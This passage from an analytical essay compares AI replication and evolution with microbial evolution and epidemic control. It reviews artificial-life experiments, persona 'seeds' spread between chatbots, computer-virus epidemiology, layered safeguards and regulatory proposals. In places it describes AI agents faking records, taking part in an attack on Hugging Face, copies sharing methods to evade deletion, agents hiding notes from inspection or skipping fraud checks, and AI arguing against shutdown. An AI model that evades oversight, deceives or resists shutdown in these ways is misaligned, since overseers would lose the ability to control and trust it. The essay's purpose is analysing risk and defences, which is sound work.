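A later paper, which shares two authors with the first, casts doubt on that explanation. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that could identify a self-copying program before it spread. When programs interacted, the detector checked about 5 million on average before finding one that copied itself. When it sampled programs made of completely random bytes, it had to check 29 million. But when the researchers made half the bytes valid instructions, random sampling took only 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction wasn't an especially good way to find self-copying programs, but it was necessary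 for them to take over, because a program that never meets another has nowhere to put its copy.

A self-copying program can appear and then vanish without taking over. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one they had written themselves, it took over in only 22% of experiments, because other programs could overwrite it before it spread.

The programming language also affected whether copying programs arose. In one language a single byte could copy itself, and copying programs took over in nearly every experiment. In another, SUBLEQ, the shortest copying program the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance. None arose in a modified version either, though 25 bytes were enough there. The open-weight models that have copied themselves in experiments take up billions of bytes, so these results give no reason to expect such a model to appear from random code. But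 people have already built models that can copy themselves when told to, so for AI, how copying begins matters less than whether the copies can spread.

Even the more open of these worlds has rules that its programs can't alter. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 experiment relied on a fixed interpreter, the software that determines what each instruction does. An AI agent on a real computer can sometimes install new software or change the settings that restrict it, though people can change those settings back.

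### Directed change in present AI

Random mutation, the source of new traits in nearly all these experiments, matters little for today's large models. Engineers often round off a model's weights to save memory. This changes most of the weights slightly and usually has little effect on how the model performs. Larger random changes tend to damage the model's abilities. Neither kind of change is likely to give a model a working way to avoid detection. An engineer can sometimes improve a model by making random changes, testing many versions and keeping the best, but then the engineer does the selecting, as a breeder does.

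Most useful changes to AI systems are aimed at a goal from the start. During training, a computer calculates how to change each weight to reduce errors or increase a reward. Fine-tuning continues this training for a narrower purpose. Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, and agents can leave notes for their successors, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with small models.

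Some people think it is a mistake to distinguish training from evolution in this way. *The Darwinian Mind of the Machine* (van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, 2026) describes the training of language models as a greatly accelerated form of evolution in an environment of text. This fits how abilities build up over many small adjustments. But training on text doesn't select models for surviving attempts to delete them, as antibiotics select bacteria that survive treatment. Whether training makes a model evasive depends on what the training rewards.

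Language models can also direct changes that would otherwise be random. Nisioti and colleagues describe Evolution through Large Models, a system in which a language model proposes changes to programs that control the shape of simulated robots. The model had learned from records of programmers' edits, including their explanations, and the system explored designs much faster than random mutation did. Directed change can still go wrong, and Nisioti and colleagues also cite cases in which models became worse after training on text they had generated themselves.

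Directed change can be faster partly because it can make several changes together. If a bacterium needs two particular mutations, each arising once in 100 million divisions, both will arise in the same division only once in ten million billion divisions. Bacteria usually have to acquire them one at a time, which is difficult if either is useless alone. An AI agent that reads why a security program blocked it could change two settings in the same minute.

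The other reason is that a useful change can reach copies that aren't descended from the one that found it. Bacteria share genes too, but they can't pick out the useful ones. In the example of the million copies, suppose an evasive copy posts its method where others can read it, and one in ten ordinary copies adopts it. The evasive share rises from 0.01% to 10% before anyone deletes any copies. The next purge then leaves about 50,000 evasive copies instead of 50.

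The same features give people more places to intervene. Nobody can prevent a mutation inside a cell, but training needs data, computing power and a measure of success.

| Kind of change | What gives it direction | Where people can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Random change to weights | Nothing, until some variants leave more copies than others | Deleting copies, or stopping them from reproducing |
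| Training and fine-tuning | A measure of error or a reward | The data, the reward, access to chips, and tests before release |
| Merging | The choice of which models to combine, and tests of the result | The choice of models and the tests |
| Inherited notes and instructions | A record of what worked before | Reading, correcting or erasing the text |

Rana and Singh treat controlling replication, controlling heredity and changing selection as separate options for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover both the model and the whole system around it. That makes sense for agents, because an agent's notes can change what its successors do even if the weights stay the same.

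The usefulness of these points of control depends on who has them. A company that trains a model on its own chips can inspect the data and cancel the run. It would lose most of that control if an agent stole computing power and could fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Notes are easier to inspect than weights, but an agent could encode them or hide them among ordinary files. For present systems, directed change makes evasion quicker to develop than the history of antibiotics suggests, but it also makes prevention easier while people still run the process.

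### Personas that users copy

Selection could act on something smaller than an AI model, such as a piece of text that people copy from one conversation to another. Lopez (2025) describes a possible case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other websites. Many belonged to people who believed they had "awakened" a persona, a character that a language model takes on in conversation. The personas tended to write about spirals, recursion and their own awareness, and encouraged users to help create more of them.

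Users spread these personas with what Lopez calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a longer record of one persona, which a user can load into a new conversation or another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for. She also found two personas exchanging messages in base64, a text encoding that most people can't read without a decoder. The users passing those messages on may not have known what they said.

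These observations show that people copied the prompts and that the prompts sometimes worked. They don't show how common the behaviour was, because Lopez searched for striking cases instead of taking a random sample. Her impression that most of the relationships were harmful has the same weakness. The effects she describes range from preventing suicide to causing it.

It is also uncertain whether natural selection was at work. Seeds vary, and copies resemble the originals, but nobody has shown that differences in wording affected how many copies a seed left. This is also the hardest of Lewontin's conditions to establish for agents.

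The timing suggests another explanation. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* reports almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Nearly all the cases Lopez could trace began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, and the number fell noticeably after OpenAI withdrew that model on 7 August. She also says that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find "their" discoveries in other people's posts.

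Independent origins count against the idea that most personas descended from earlier ones. Many people in a town can catch Legionnaires' disease in the same week, but they usually get it from a contaminated water system, not from one another, so cleaning the system ends the outbreak. GPT-4o may have been a common source too, producing similar personas for thousands of users who never saw a seed. Some copying clearly happened as well, since seeds worked on other models and new cases appeared after GPT-4o was withdrawn. Lopez's evidence doesn't show how much the common source and copying each contributed.

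OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, after users campaigned for its return. This resembles Hendrycks's prediction that people will keep AI systems that would be disruptive to switch off. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation for the model's behaviour towards users is mostly "emergent" parasitism, in which a pattern that happens to perpetuate itself spreads without anyone intending it. She also raises the possibility that the behaviour was a deliberate tactic, but people can become attached to a product that has no plan.

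A commenter on Lopez's post questioned the word "parasitic". If users sincerely believe that a persona is a suffering being, they may spread its messages to help it, much as religious believers spread their faith. The commenter thought that an account of the spread that ignored those beliefs would explain little. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't stop something from being a parasite. She is right about the definition, but the commenter's point matters for predicting which prompts will spread, because that requires knowing what makes people want to share them.

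*Persona Parasitology*, a post by Raymond Douglas, makes the comparison more exact by arguing that the pattern of text reproduces, while the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern that produces it spreads harmfully. Douglas expects the harm to depend on how the pattern spreads. A pattern that relies on a long private relationship does better if the user stays well, whereas one that spreads through AI training data needs the user only long enough to post something online.

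He also lists reasons the comparison could fail. People can mix pieces of text far more freely than parasites exchange genes, so there may be no stable strains. Companies replace models every few months and can change the environment in which the patterns spread. Language models can also reason about what works, which would make the patterns' evolution less blind.

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop, each suited to a particular way of spreading. Unlike many writers who compare AI with living things, he also said what would count against his view: if the pattern still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. He expected new versions to get past filters within months if companies began to suppress the personas. To test this, researchers would have to collect dated seeds, work out which ones people had copied from which, and check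 whether the versions that survived a filter had inherited what got them through. New wording alone wouldn't show selection, because a user who sees a post deleted can write another one.

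## Which methods of disease control carry over to AI

Doctors and public health officials have controlled many diseases without stopping microbes from evolving. They isolate dangerous samples, look for new cases, vaccinate people and combine drugs. Each method relies on some property of microbes, so it will work against AI systems only if they share that property or people can get the same effect another way.

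Engineers have used several of these methods against computer viruses since the late 1980s, which provides a partial test of whether the methods carry over to AI. Some worked well, and others worked only after the engineers changed them.

### Laboratory containment and AI Safety Levels

American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, a student can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench and wash her hands afterwards. At level 4, researchers who study Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply, and filters clean the air before it leaves the building. The level depends mainly on how severe a disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

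Researchers know these things from earlier infections. They also know that a virus can leave a laboratory only by a few physical routes, such as the air, a needle or an infected worker, and that it can't search for a gap in a glove. People still make mistakes. In 1978 a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox and died.

In 2023 Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, requiring stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

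It is harder to assign a risk level to an AI model than to a virus. Scientists can learn from past outbreaks what a virus does, but developers of a new model have to rely on tests that may miss an ability. The model can also become more dangerous later if someone connects it to new tools. Laboratories keep Ebola away from the public, whereas AI companies usually want to sell their models to as many people as possible.

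Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still uses the levels to describe safeguards on existing models, but not to set requirements for future ones, because the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It now describes the arguments a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, the developer should make a strong case that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its level 3 protections for such models. These protections include filters, access rules for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security for the weights.

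Anthropic's promise to pause has become conditional. The company commits to delaying its most capable models if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case for safety, or if all its competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. A laboratory with a broken air filter couldn't use that argument to keep working, partly because inspectors hold its rivals to the same rules. Anthropic itself says outside bodies should judge every leading developer's case for safety.

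Anthropic removed self-replication from its safety levels in stages. Its 2023 policy automatically required stricter safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint that required more testing instead, because it had decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't justify level 3 protections.

### What epidemic models predicted about computer viruses

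In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted a mathematical model of epidemics to computers. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the model, in which every computer is either infected or clean. On any day, an infected computer has some chance of infecting another, which they call the virus's birth rate, and some chance that its owner will find and remove the virus, which they call the death rate. The virus dies out if its birth rate is below its death rate, but if the birth rate is higher, the virus may spread until it reaches a steady level.

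Kephart and White's model follows the rule that the reproduction number must exceed 1 for an infection to spread, but it differs from the biological model in one respect. According to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), they used a random network with one-way links. Someone who gets programs from a colleague doesn't necessarily give any back, whereas most contact that spreads disease works in both directions.

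The epidemic model helps explain why most computer viruses spread so little. IBM monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years and found fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses for DOS, then the main PC operating system. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses being below the epidemic threshold. The viruses that did spread took months or years to do so, because people mostly swapped floppy disks within small circles.

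The simple model was worse at explaining how few computers the successful viruses infected. If *b* is the birth rate and *d* the death rate, the infected share should settle at

1 − *d*/*b*

A virus with a birth rate five times its death rate should therefore infect 80% of computers. For one in a thousand to be infected, the birth rate would have to exceed the death rate by only 0.1%. Real computer viruses persisted at very low levels, and it seemed unlikely that all of them had birth and death rates so nearly equal.

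In 2001 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, proposed a solution. They noted that many viruses travelled by email and assumed that the connections between users resembled those of the internet. In such a scale-free network, most members have few connections and a few, called hubs, have a huge number. Let λ be the rate at which a virus crosses one connection, divided by the rate at which people remove it. From their equations, the threshold is

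λ = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

where *k* is a computer's number of connections and the brackets mean an average. If every computer has 10 connections, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.1. If 99% have 5 and the rest have 505, the average is still 10, but the threshold falls to about 0.004. In the scale-free networks they studied, the average of *k*² grows without limit as the network gets larger, so the threshold falls towards zero.

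A virus in a very large network of this kind can therefore persist however slowly it spreads, but a slow virus infects very few computers. With an average of six connections per computer and λ at 0.05, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula gives an infection level of about 0.25%. The same virus would die out if every computer had exactly six connections. The formula fits the low infection levels in the real data without requiring that viruses spread only just fast enough to survive.

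Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are low but not zero. eWeek's *Under the Microscope* reports another objection, from the mathematical biologist Alun Lloyd, that the model lets a cured computer catch the virus again. That assumption is reasonable if the owner only deletes the virus, but not if the owner also fixes the flaw that let it in.

The result suggests protecting the hubs. In a model described in *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks*, immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection. For AI, the hubs might be companies that rent out graphics chips and sites that distribute software. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack, for instance, found one another through a shared software store.

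The Slammer worm of 2003 spread by sending itself to random internet addresses rather than by following contacts between people. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most of about 75,000 vulnerable computers within ten minutes. In 1995, White and colleagues had written that almost nothing about computer viruses was growing exponentially, though they also warned that global networks could let viruses spread remarkably fast. How fast an AI program spread would likewise depend on how it found its next computer.

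### Surveillance and reporting

Health officials look for new cases so they can isolate patients and trace their contacts. This worked well against SARS in 2003, because patients usually became most infectious after they fell ill. It worked less well against COVID-19, which many people passed on before they had symptoms. Unlike either virus, an AI system might be able to control when it shows signs of a problem.

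Surveillance transferred well to computing, at least inside companies. Kephart, White and Chess (1993), in *Computers and epidemiology*, reported that a single place in an organisation to report viruses and coordinate the response was extremely effective. If an employee found a virus, staff could check the computers of everyone who had shared disks with them.

Counts of reports can mislead, though, because they also depend on how hard people look. In March 1992 the news media predicted that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of computers. People rushed to buy antivirus software, and reports of viruses reached a record. White and colleagues found that reports rose because people were discovering infections they already had, not because viruses were spreading faster. The most common was an older virus called Stoned, which turned up about three times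 as often as Michelangelo. A rise in reported AI incidents after a frightening news story could also come from people looking harder.

AI developers can record much more than health officials can. Anthropic plans to gather logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. But logs help only if someone acts on them and AI agents can't alter them. OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face attack, and some of those agents had faked records.

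### Vaccines, patches and computer immune systems

A vaccine trains a person's immune system to recognise a microbe. If enough people are immune, the disease dies out even though some remain unprotected. In the simplest model, the share of people who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, where R is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For a disease with an R of 5, that share is 80%. Vaccination works best if the features the immune system recognises change slowly.

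A patch, or software update, can be more effective than a vaccine because it completely removes the flaw that an attack relies on. It is also easier to distribute, but people still have to install it. Six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw the worm used.

Patching gives less protection against an AI program that can plan. Suppose such a program has an R of 4 and owners patch 90% of computers against the flaw it uses. R then falls to 0.4. If the program can find a different flaw in half of the patched computers, 55% of all computers remain open to it and R is 2.2.

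Antivirus software also did less to suppress viruses worldwide than one might expect. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani analysed records of 814 viruses and found that strains typically lasted six to fourteen months, although software to remove them was usually available within days or weeks. Changes in computers mattered more. White and colleagues found that viruses that infect program files declined after Windows became popular, because Windows often wouldn't start with such a virus in memory and the owner had to fix the computer. Viruses in the part of a disk that starts the computer generally didn't interfere with Windows, and by 1995 they caused nearly 90% of incidents. The group had predicted in 1994 that this trend would continue.

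Clean water reduced cholera by preventing infections. Similarly, making stolen computing power harder to use could do more to contain AI programs that run on it than recognising each new program would.

Kephart and his colleagues also tried to build a computer immune system, because they expected viruses on global networks to spread faster than people could respond. Decoy programs would catch a virus, a central computer would work out how to recognise it, and other computers would automatically receive the result. IBM and Symantec developed this into a product around 2000, and automatic updates are now routine. Sharing defences this way differs from biology, since one person's immune system can't pass its defences to everyone else's.

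Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico copied the immune system more closely. The body destroys many immature immune cells that react to its own tissue. Similarly, the group generated random detectors and discarded those that matched a computer's normal activity, so that the rest would respond only to unusual activity. But a computer's normal activity changes whenever someone installs a program, while a body's own tissue changes much less. Such a system therefore has to keep relearning what is normal, or it will produce false alarms.

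Computer defences can also damage what they protect, as an immune system does in an autoimmune disease. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An automatic system for stopping AI agents would need a way to test and reverse its own updates.

### Combined drugs and layered safeguards

Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Suppose a patient carries a billion of the bacteria, and one in 10 million resists a first drug and one in 100 million resists a second. The first drug alone would leave about 100 resistant cells, and the second alone about 10. If resistance to one drug doesn't affect resistance to the other, only one cell in a million billion resists both, so there is about a one-in-a-million chance that the patient has any cells that resist both.

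This works only if the doctor gives the drugs together. If the doctor uses one first, the 100 survivors can grow back to a billion, all resistant to that drug, and about 10 of those will resist the second drug too.

The same arithmetic applies to layered safeguards for AI. If three safeguards each miss one harmful action in 100, and their misses are unrelated, one harmful action in a million gets past all three. But if half of each safeguard's misses come from a blind spot they all share, at least one in 200 does. Drugs used in combination can share a weakness too, since a single pump in a bacterium can sometimes expel several of them.

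Safeguards of different kinds therefore protect better than several copies of one. Anthropic's level 3 protections combine filters, access rules and security for the model weights, which are less likely to fail together. Having one AI model check another from the same company is a weaker form of layering, because both may have learned the same mistakes. The comparison also supports cutting off access as soon as any safeguard detects an attack. An attacker who can keep trying faces the safeguards one after another, like bacteria treated with one drug at a time.

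### Why smallpox could be eradicated

Boudry points out that, after centuries of effort, smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Health workers had a good vaccine, but several unusual features of the disease also helped them. The table compares these features with those of an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers and those of a model whose weights anyone can download.

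| Smallpox | Model on its developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| It infected only humans, so it couldn't return from animals | It runs only where the developer allows | It runs on any suitable computer |
| Nearly every case had a visible rash | The developer can log every use | Nobody can see every use |
| One vaccination usually protected people for years | One update can change every copy | Old copies remain after an update |
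| People who recovered didn't carry the virus | The developer can delete every copy it holds | Someone can restart a stored copy years later |

A developer could eradicate a model it had never released. The main exception would be if someone had stolen a copy. Eradicating a widely downloaded model would be harder than eradicating smallpox, because a file doesn't need to infect anyone to survive.

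Older computer viruses mostly became rare when the machines they depended on disappeared. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread between computers that started from floppy disks. After hard disks became standard, IBM's researchers saw it only once among the computers they monitored between 1991 and 1995. Large AI models also depend on particular hardware, but people are building more of it every year.

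### What AI gives defenders and what it takes away

Defenders have some advantages against AI that they lack against microbes. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and defenders can contact them, whereas a new disease has no manufacturer. These companies can keep logs, close accounts and revoke the passwords an agent uses. Because copies of a model are identical, the companies can also correct a fault once and send the change to every copy they control.

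The same uniformity is dangerous until someone finds the fault, because every copy has it. In the 1840s many Irish farmers grew one variety of potato, the Lumper, from pieces of earlier potatoes, so the plants were nearly identical. A blight then arrived that could kill almost all of them, because they shared the same weakness.

AI systems can also plan around defences within minutes, and they can argue with the person about to switch them off, whereas a virus can't persuade a quarantine officer to release it. Müller and colleagues warn that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, especially if the systems can also act on their own.

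Defenders lose most of their advantages once copies of an AI system are running on other people's computers. Preventing an escape therefore deserves more effort for AI than for a disease that doctors can vaccinate against or treat after it spreads.

### Proposals to control AI reproduction

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry put prevention first. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their main recommendation as "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. In the abstract of their April paper, they propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. For example, a company could require approval for new copies, track modified versions, and stop using agents that got good results by breaking rules.

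Absolute control would be difficult now that people have downloaded open-weight models onto their own computers. A government would have to monitor a great deal of private computing to prevent every unauthorised copy. Controlling an outbreak only requires keeping the reproduction number below 1. But Müller and colleagues have a reason to ask for more, because defenders wouldn't know the number in advance and it could rise as the copies changed.

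Boudry supports a narrower measure from their paper, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. It would still allow ordinary copying, such as a hospital downloading a model and running it on ten machines. A ban wouldn't stop a determined criminal, but it would give companies a clear rule and governments a reason to act before anyone was hurt. It also wouldn't on its own prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out by agents OpenAI never decided to release.

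Using obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones, as Boudry suggests, could cause new problems if the obedient systems can copy themselves. In 2003 somebody released a worm called Welchia, which removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. But Welchia overloaded networks as it searched for more computers. Defenders could avoid this by running their AI systems only on computers whose owners had agreed to it.

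### An office agent under Rana and Singh's assessment

Rana and Singh want regulators to consider a model's abilities and also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment covers five properties. They argue for starting soon, citing Continual Harness, an experimental system in which an agent can improve its own instructions, skills and memory without stopping.

Their method can also be applied to an ordinary case, such as an imaginary agent that processes invoices for a furniture company. The last column gives examples of limits the company could set.

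| Property | The invoice agent | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making copies | It starts up to 20 helpers at the end of each month | The helpers stop when the invoices are done |
| Inheritance | New helpers read notes that earlier ones left | Staff keep dated versions and can restore an old one |
| Variation | It rewrites the notes and its own instructions | Staff approve changes to the instructions |
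| Selection | The company keeps whichever version processes most invoices | The company also counts errors and broken rules |
| Access | It uses email, a web browser and the accounting system | It can't rent computers or open new accounts |

The agent has all five properties, so it could evolve inside the company. If one version learned to skip a slow fraud check, it would process more invoices, and the company might keep it for that reason, even though nobody had asked for an agent that ignores fraud.

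That doesn't make it likely to escape. Employees decide which version to keep, and if the agent can't rent computers, it may have nowhere else to run. Many useful office agents will have all five properties to some degree, so a rule that treated each one as an emergency would be unworkable.

Rana and Singh therefore add conditions for release. Agents shouldn't acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. They should run in isolated environments, and each version should carry a digital signature that lets its owner identify and revoke it. An independent system should log risky actions, and developers should test whether the agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations.

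Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records covering instructions, memory, tools and changes to models. If a harmful instruction got into the invoice agent's notes, its developer could use the records to find which later versions had inherited it, much as a food company traces a contaminated ingredient.

These conditions are more practical than a general order to control AI reproduction. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they mostly provide yes-or-no rules. They don't say, for example, how often an agent may fail a shutdown test or how many copies it may make before a regulator should step in.

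### The dispute over the precautionary principle

Müller and colleagues use the precautionary principle to argue for immediate regulation. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment and development, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent serious or irreversible damage.

They accept that experts disagree about the danger from AI, but because the possibilities include the collapse of human society, they think people should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that companies reveal too little about their work for anyone to be confident about timing, and that progress could speed itself up. By the time the danger was obvious, it might be too late to prevent it.

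Boudry objects that the principle counts the possible harm of a new technology but tends to ignore the harm of doing without it. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution caused by the fossil fuels used instead. He also mentions the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over rare blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more clots. The vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks less clearly for young people when few of them were catching the virus, but the example shows that waiting can lead to deaths. Delaying AI could also delay new medicines.

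Müller and colleagues draw a stronger rule from the Rio Declaration than it contains. Under the Declaration, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures, but governments don't have to plan around the worst outcome any expert considers possible. The stronger rule could justify almost any restriction, because some experts think AI might kill everyone.

Boudry accepts that some precaution is justified. He notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for truly terrible and irreversible risks. If the experts who fear a catastrophe are right, Boudry writes, even enormous benefits wouldn't justify gambling with civilisation.

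The cost of a measure therefore matters a good deal. If a ban on releasing self-replicating agents costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit is $10 billion. The ban would be worthwhile even if the estimated reduction were five times too high. If central control of all AI reproduction cost $1 trillion, it would have to reduce the chance by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, and nobody knows enough about AI to say whether it would.
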